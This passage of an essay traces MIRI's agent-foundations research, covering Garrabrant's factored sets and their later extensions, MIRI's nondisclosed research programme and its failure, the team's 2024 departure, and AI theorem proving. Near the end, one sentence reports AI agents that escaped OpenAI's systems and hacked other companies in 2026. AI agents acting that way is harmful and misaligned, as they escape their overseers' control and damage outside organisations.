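The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that it was not quite right to call this relation causal. He still defended part of it, because the contents of three envelopes do seem to come before the contents of all ten. If Alice could mishear, what she heard would no longer be the same variable as the contents of the three envelopes, and it would not come before Bob's knowledge. Garrabrant endorsed this reply and thought it pointed to his main disagreement with Pearl. In Garrabrant's theory, a variable is only the information it carries, so two variables with the same information cannot occur at different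 times.

When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from an inferred "before", Garrabrant answered, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." He offered some partial answers, including that if X is before Y, anything orthogonal to Y, and so useless for learning about Y, is also useless for learning about X.

Cousin_it also objected that one can factor the Game of Life in many ways, each with its own order. Garrabrant accepted this but argued that probabilities can single out a starting point. For example, a machine might have two cells and, at each step, keep the first and replace the second with a record of whether the two differ. If the cells start out independent, with probabilities other than one half, they are correlated a step later.

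Christiano also criticized the presentation. One can think of each variable in a causal graph as a function of its parents and an independent source of noise. On his reading, factored sets keep the noise, drop the graph and let the observed variables be any functions of the noise. He thought the talk had made this harder to see by emphasizing factored sets rather than variables. Garrabrant replied that graphs seem natural here only to someone who starts from Pearl's work. The researcher Koen Holtman added that the name draws attention to how one splits the world into variables, although much of Garrabrant's work concerns an equivalent of the graph's arrows. Holtman still saw a case for that emphasis, because different splits can lead to very different causal graphs.

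Rohin Shah drafted a summary for the Alignment Newsletter that compared the project with deep learning, where a network learns the relevant features from data instead of people specifying them. Oliver Habryka, a sympathetic reader, wrote in a later review for LessWrong that he had thought about factored sets a good deal but kept going back to Pearl's diagrams.

### Uses for embedded agents

Garrabrant was more interested in modelling agents than in analysing data. The 2021 paper gives exact definitions for modelling agents but labels this whole discussion speculative, and he expected some of the ideas to be dead ends.

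Under one definition, an agent observes an event if its choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens and, when the event does not happen, to everything the agent cares about. The agent can then safely choose as if the event will happen. To observe a variable, the agent must split into parts, one for each value. The agent with four umbrella policies splits into one part for rain and one for sun.

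Two puzzles from decision theory show what the definition excludes. In one version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in a transparent box only if it expects that the agent would leave a smaller prize behind on seeing the box full. The agent sees the money but does not observe it in Garrabrant's sense, because its policy affects whether the money is there. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money on tails. On heads, it pays the agent a larger sum, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent does not observe the coin in Garrabrant's sense either, because what it would do on tails affects what it receives on heads.

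Garrabrant also defines when a counterfactual is clear. One changes some factors by copying their values from another world and leaves the rest alone. If X and V are the factors, "what if X had been different?" has one answer, but "what if Y had been different?" has two, because one could change either X or V. This may explain why some counterfactuals seem well defined and others do not, but applying the definition requires having the factors first. It does not explain how the program in the five-and-ten problem should factor a world that contains its own source code.

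Factored sets can also re-express much of the theory of Cartesian frames. A model with two factors is in effect a frame, except that it doesn't specify which factor is the agent and which is the environment. A model with three factors can represent a football player, the player's teammates and everything else, with the first two factors together representing the team. Garrabrant thought factored sets captured a meaningful notion of time, which frames had mostly failed to do.

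Garrabrant also hoped to return to logical induction and infer from a logical inductor's probabilities which mathematical facts depend on which others. The fair-coin problem is an obstacle, because its four equally likely cases make X, Y and V pairwise independent, which no factored set allows. He expected a logical inductor to produce situations like this many times, at least approximately.

### From finite sets to infinite ones

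The two main follow-ups first appeared in December 2024, after MIRI had parted with the team. *Factored Space Models* still covers only finite sets, but it makes the case against causal graphs precise. One example involves the energies of the particles in a gas, the temperature (which is a function of those energies) and a noisy thermometer reading. Once either the energies or the temperature is known, the other provides no further information about the reading. In a causal graph, these two facts would imply that the reading is independent of both, which is false, so no causal graph can represent all the independences and dependences correctly.

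Garrabrant and colleagues rename orthogonality "structural independence" and show how to turn any causal graph into a factored space. The construction gives each variable one factor for every combination of values its parents can take. Among the graph's variables, structural independence matches d-separation, and "before" matches being an ancestor. If a graph captures a distribution's independences exactly, some factored space does too, but the reverse is not always true.

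Infinite sets had been an open problem since 2021. Garrabrant conjectured that the fundamental theorem would extend to finitely many factors with infinitely many values, but he did not expect it to hold for infinitely many factors. In an endless series of coin tosses with one factor per toss, whether all the tosses are heads and whether all are tails both depend on every factor, so these two variables should not count as orthogonal. Yet however biased the coins are, at least one of the outcomes, all heads or all tails, has probability zero, which makes the two variables independent in every product distribution.

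In *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2025), Mayer, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, proves a version of the theorem for any number of factors, including continuous ones. Mayer fixes a reference distribution, considers only distributions that assign probability zero to the same events, and defines histories relative to that reference. In the coin example, at least one of the two variables is then constant except on an event of probability zero, so its history is empty. The two variables therefore count as orthogonal, contrary to Garrabrant's intuition, and the theorem holds.

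This answers only a modified form of the question about infinite sets. Mayer shows that some reference is necessary, with an example of two continuous factors in which no single definition of history works for every reference distribution. Mayer also applies the theory to Pearl's structural causal models, in which observed variables are functions of independent background variables, and infers a causal direction in a toy case.

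A separate question is decidability, or whether a computer can always determine from a list of independences whether X must be before Y. Searching through ever larger models can show that the order need not hold, but it cannot show that the order must hold unless one knows how large a model to check. For any given number of observable worlds, a sufficient size exists because there are only finitely many patterns of shared and unshared factors to distinguish, but in 2021 Garrabrant had no way to compute it. The theorems in the two later papers do not provide a way to compute it either, since they describe which independences follow from factors that are already known.

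## From closed research to the end of the team

While Garrabrant developed these frameworks in public, MIRI was putting more of its effort into a programme that outsiders saw little of. The programme began in 2017 and ran alongside agent foundations. That December, MIRI (2017) told donors that it hoped to hire about ten more research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. If hiring went well, it expected its budget to grow from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019.

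The plan followed from MIRI's view that the developers of a safe human-level AI would have to know what problem each part of the system was working on. MIRI also expected that most ways of building AI would produce systems that took years to make safe, so someone had to look early for an approach that made the job easier.

### An alternative to gradient descent

Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numerical settings in directions that should reduce its errors. The finished network may work well even though nobody can say how. In his 2018 strategy update, Nate Soares wrote that MIRI was looking for entirely new foundations to replace this method. MIRI wanted them to apply as broadly as gradient descent and be transparent from the start, even if they were less efficient.

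The ideas for what MIRI later called its 2017-initiated directions came from Soares, Benya Fallenstein and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The researchers built software to test their intuitions. They wrote much of it in the programming language Haskell and often reasoned about it using type theory, a branch of mathematical logic.

The goal was still deconfusion. Soares warned that people who weren't excited by logical inductors probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either, and that its algorithms would not soon be doing practical tasks like sorting cat pictures. The main change was that Soares believed excellent engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new directions, whereas MIRI had only known how to speed up its earlier research with an unusual kind of mathematician.

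### Closed by default

In the same update, Soares explained why MIRI had made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific expected benefit to safety.

One reason was that a better understanding of minds might help people build more powerful AI. Soares thought a successful theory of alignment might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory in this respect, and that people might need years to find out which. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. It keeps track of rounding errors but does not make computers any faster, so its discoverer could safely publish it. Probability theory can't classify pictures by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning.

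He accepted that this worry would matter less if human-level AI was very close, since MIRI's results would then have little time to influence how people built it. But MIRI's researchers disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if human-level AI was near.

Soares also said that researchers reported shying away from ideas whose risks they had not yet thought through, and thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. He doubted that outsiders were missing much. He considered most of MIRI's research at the time to be, at best, like Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists did not need to read because they could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into a few equations.

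He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder for MIRI to recruit and evaluate researchers, and for donors to evaluate MIRI. MIRI would also receive less outside feedback, and researchers elsewhere would have fewer of its insights to build on. He still predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall.

Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, disagreed after working under the policy. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that secret research lacks the feedback public research gets, and that in his impression this slows it significantly. He accepted that some work, such as dangerous AI capabilities research, should stay private. But MIRI's secrecy had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he had never understood how the results were supposed to do any good. As he described it, the idea was that "something would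 happen" if the researchers came up with something good enough.

Both men were relying on their own and their colleagues' experience, and both could be right. Closed research may make it easier to have ideas but harder to find out which ones are wrong. Readers' comments on the public frameworks, for example, caught a false claim about Cartesian frames and exposed a weakness in factored sets.

### What failed in 2020

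In its December update, MIRI (2020) reported limited progress on the research directions it had started in 2017. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was not sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders couldn't tell either, because MIRI had kept the technical details private. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and some moved on to other experiments.

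Soares was giving up on an alternative to gradient descent, but agent foundations research continued. A forum post described MIRI as giving up on its current approach to agent foundations, and an employee replied that MIRI was scaling back only the research directions it had started in 2017. In the same update, MIRI named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as its two most interesting pieces of public work that year. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel of how to reason when the true environment may not be among one's hypotheses.

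The team's position weakened nonetheless. The move to remote work and changes in membership disrupted its research but never stopped it. Its two main supporters, Soares and Yudkowsky, were also losing confidence in technical work generally. According to a MIRI employee, both would have said in 2020 that they were working on a technical research agenda every day, but neither would have said so by 2023.

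### The turn to policy

By then MIRI's leaders saw more hope in persuading governments. GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, which made the time left for research look shorter. The public had also been more receptive than the leaders expected to arguments that AI could cause human extinction. In 2023, US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to a doomsday scenario.

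In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, set out a strategy to promote an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, explain the danger to a broad audience, and continue MIRI's alignment research. He wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority, but he also promised to expand the research team. A colleague disagreed in an added note, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term, and that MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory useful to regulators.

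About five months later, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent-foundations team would leave at the end of June to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about whether this kind of work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, with MIRI handling its donations and administration. They decided that parting ways made more sense, though they praised the team's "stellar work".

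Lack of money does not seem to have been the cause. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) projected that it would have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, after spending about $5.6 million that year. It had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019. MIRI did have reasons to limit its spending, because it aims to keep at least two years of reserves, was hiring for its new teams and did not know whether donors who had supported alignment research would also pay for policy work. But it could have afforded to keep a small team, and fiscal sponsorship with separate funds would have cost it much less.

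### What is a pause for?

The announcement puzzled some of MIRI's supporters on LessWrong. One commenter could see why agent foundations no longer fitted an organisation that campaigned for a pause in AI development. But the commenter argued that the benefit of a pause is the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor research on problems that somebody has to solve before the pause ends. Another argued that the value of a delay is its length multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insights, so a year's delay with no useful research gains almost nothing.

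Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. It was open to projects that would be valuable if a pause happened, and to projects that would be valuable without one. But its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though Bensinger thought it was good that the research existed.

This reason differs from the one in the announcement. If the only problem were that results would come too late, a long pause would solve it, and MIRI would have grounds to keep the team as long as it thought a pause was possible. Bensinger's reply implies that the leaders doubted the research would be among the best uses of the extra time. They did not publish a detailed argument for this, so outsiders have little to assess beyond the leaders' judgement.

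Soares and Yudkowsky also believed that people at humanity's present level of intelligence should not attempt technical alignment at all. They thought people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, for example by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. That would explain why a campaign for a pause need not come with a large alignment programme. The commenter who asked about the pause had anticipated this argument and answered that one would still want to give those smarter people as much earlier work as possible.

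Another supporter had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that the research might be critical and should be ready for a period when AI could help with it. The supporter never published the letter and, after talking to the team, concluded that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and choose their agenda, than in one whose leaders had lost hope in their work. A third commenter thought the separation could help both sides, since MIRI could take more controversial positions and the researchers could seek money from people who disagreed with those positions.

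### When AI can prove theorems

By late 2026 AI could do a large part of what the draft letter had imagined. In November, Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof took 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

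AI that can do this may well be able to settle questions that agent-foundations researchers have already stated exactly. For example, Garrabrant left open in 2021 how large a factored set one has to check before concluding that one variable must come before another.

Many of the field's questions are not in that form. Bernhard Riemann stated his conjecture precisely, but there is no agreed definition of what would have happened if the program in the five-and-ten problem had taken the other bill. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis gives an example of how much can depend on this stage. As soon as he conceived of a theorem, he knew that it was true and that proving it would be straightforward, though the details would fill hundreds of pages. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express.

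Definitions in agent foundations also have to fit the world. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* points out that mathematics does not require this of its axioms. A computer could check Garrabrant's proof that control excludes observation, but it could not check in the same way whether his definition of "observe" is the right one for a theory of agents.

In mid-2026, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the organisers of a seminar on alignment theory made a similar distinction in *AFFINE a retrospective*. They predicted that AI would improve faster at research within an established framework, where good answers are easier to recognise and reward, than at finding new frameworks. They quoted Demski, who felt that Claude 4.8 was past "some sort of tipping point" and let him keep making progress. They expected that people who understand the problem would still have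 to find the right questions. But the organisers train people to find such questions, and proofs of known conjectures do not test whether AI can learn to do so too.

The draft letter was therefore right that AI would soon be able to help, at least with proofs. Rapid progress also supports Soares and Yudkowsky's fear that there is little time left. As AI gets better at proving theorems, people who can pose good questions become more valuable, but they may still not find those questions before others build AI that nobody can control.

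### The researchers after MIRI

When Demski wrote in August 2024 about leaving, he had been out of work for over a month and was asking readers to fund him through monthly donations. He continued the same research. His main question, which he calls tiling, is when an agent that can modify itself will preserve some desirable property, such as one that makes it safe. He regards this as a question about trust, because copying the property is easy but the agent has to trust a successor that may be smarter than it is and whose actions it can't predict in detail. Demski hopes the answer will also show when humans can justifiably trust AI.

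Logical inductors trust their own later probabilities in a limited sense, but they don't make decisions. Demski studies agents that do. His paper *Understanding Trust*, written with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, treats self-modification as a separate kind of action with known and certain effects. According to his *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), the 2025 sequel *Communication & Trust* drops this separation and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, which is closer to the situation of an embedded agent. Demski considers the sequel an incremental improvement. He had funding for 2025 and 2026 and was seeking more for 2027.

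Most of Demski's hope rests on a theory by Sam Eisenstat, another researcher on the team. Eisenstat's *Condensation* is about how to choose latent variables, the unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain what it observes. Demski's review, also titled *Condensation*, compares the theory to John Wentworth's earlier work on natural abstractions. Demski hopes the theory will help to define agency and alignment in a way that still works when an agent changes the concepts it uses to describe the world. Garrabrant continued his work on factored sets as a co-author of *Factored Space Models*.

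The researchers did not get a direct replacement for MIRI. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and applied for a grant on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. They received relatively little, and individual researchers kept applying for funding separately. The research-training programme MATS now lists Demski as a research scientist at AFFINE.

In 2026 AFFINE held its first month-long seminar, for thirty participants in the Czech Republic, with Demski and Kosoy among the mentors. Participants taught one another, and the organisers told them not to aim for results they could finish in a month. Participants valued the seminar, rating their willingness to recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 on average, but it is too early to know whether it will produce research. AFFINE plans a second seminar in January and wants to create a longer fellowship and eventually a permanent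 hub. It has applied for a grant to fund the event and pay the three core organisers the minimum wage for two months.

The field also has regular meetings outside AFFINE. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) announced a five-day agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University for March 2026, the third in a series, with about 35 places.

MIRI's new work has reached far more people. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, became a bestseller. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled that a member of Congress had held up the book in the chamber. They also described AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's systems and hacked other companies in the summer of 2026, so public attention had not yet brought the halt MIRI wanted.

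During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked which of its past projects had succeeded and how it could tell. One employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent-foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said the same of the book. The employee described a large research push in 2020 and 2021 as the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. The agent-foundations team, the employee argued, had done a lot of good research, and many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The employee did not say whether any of those ideas had made an AI system safer.
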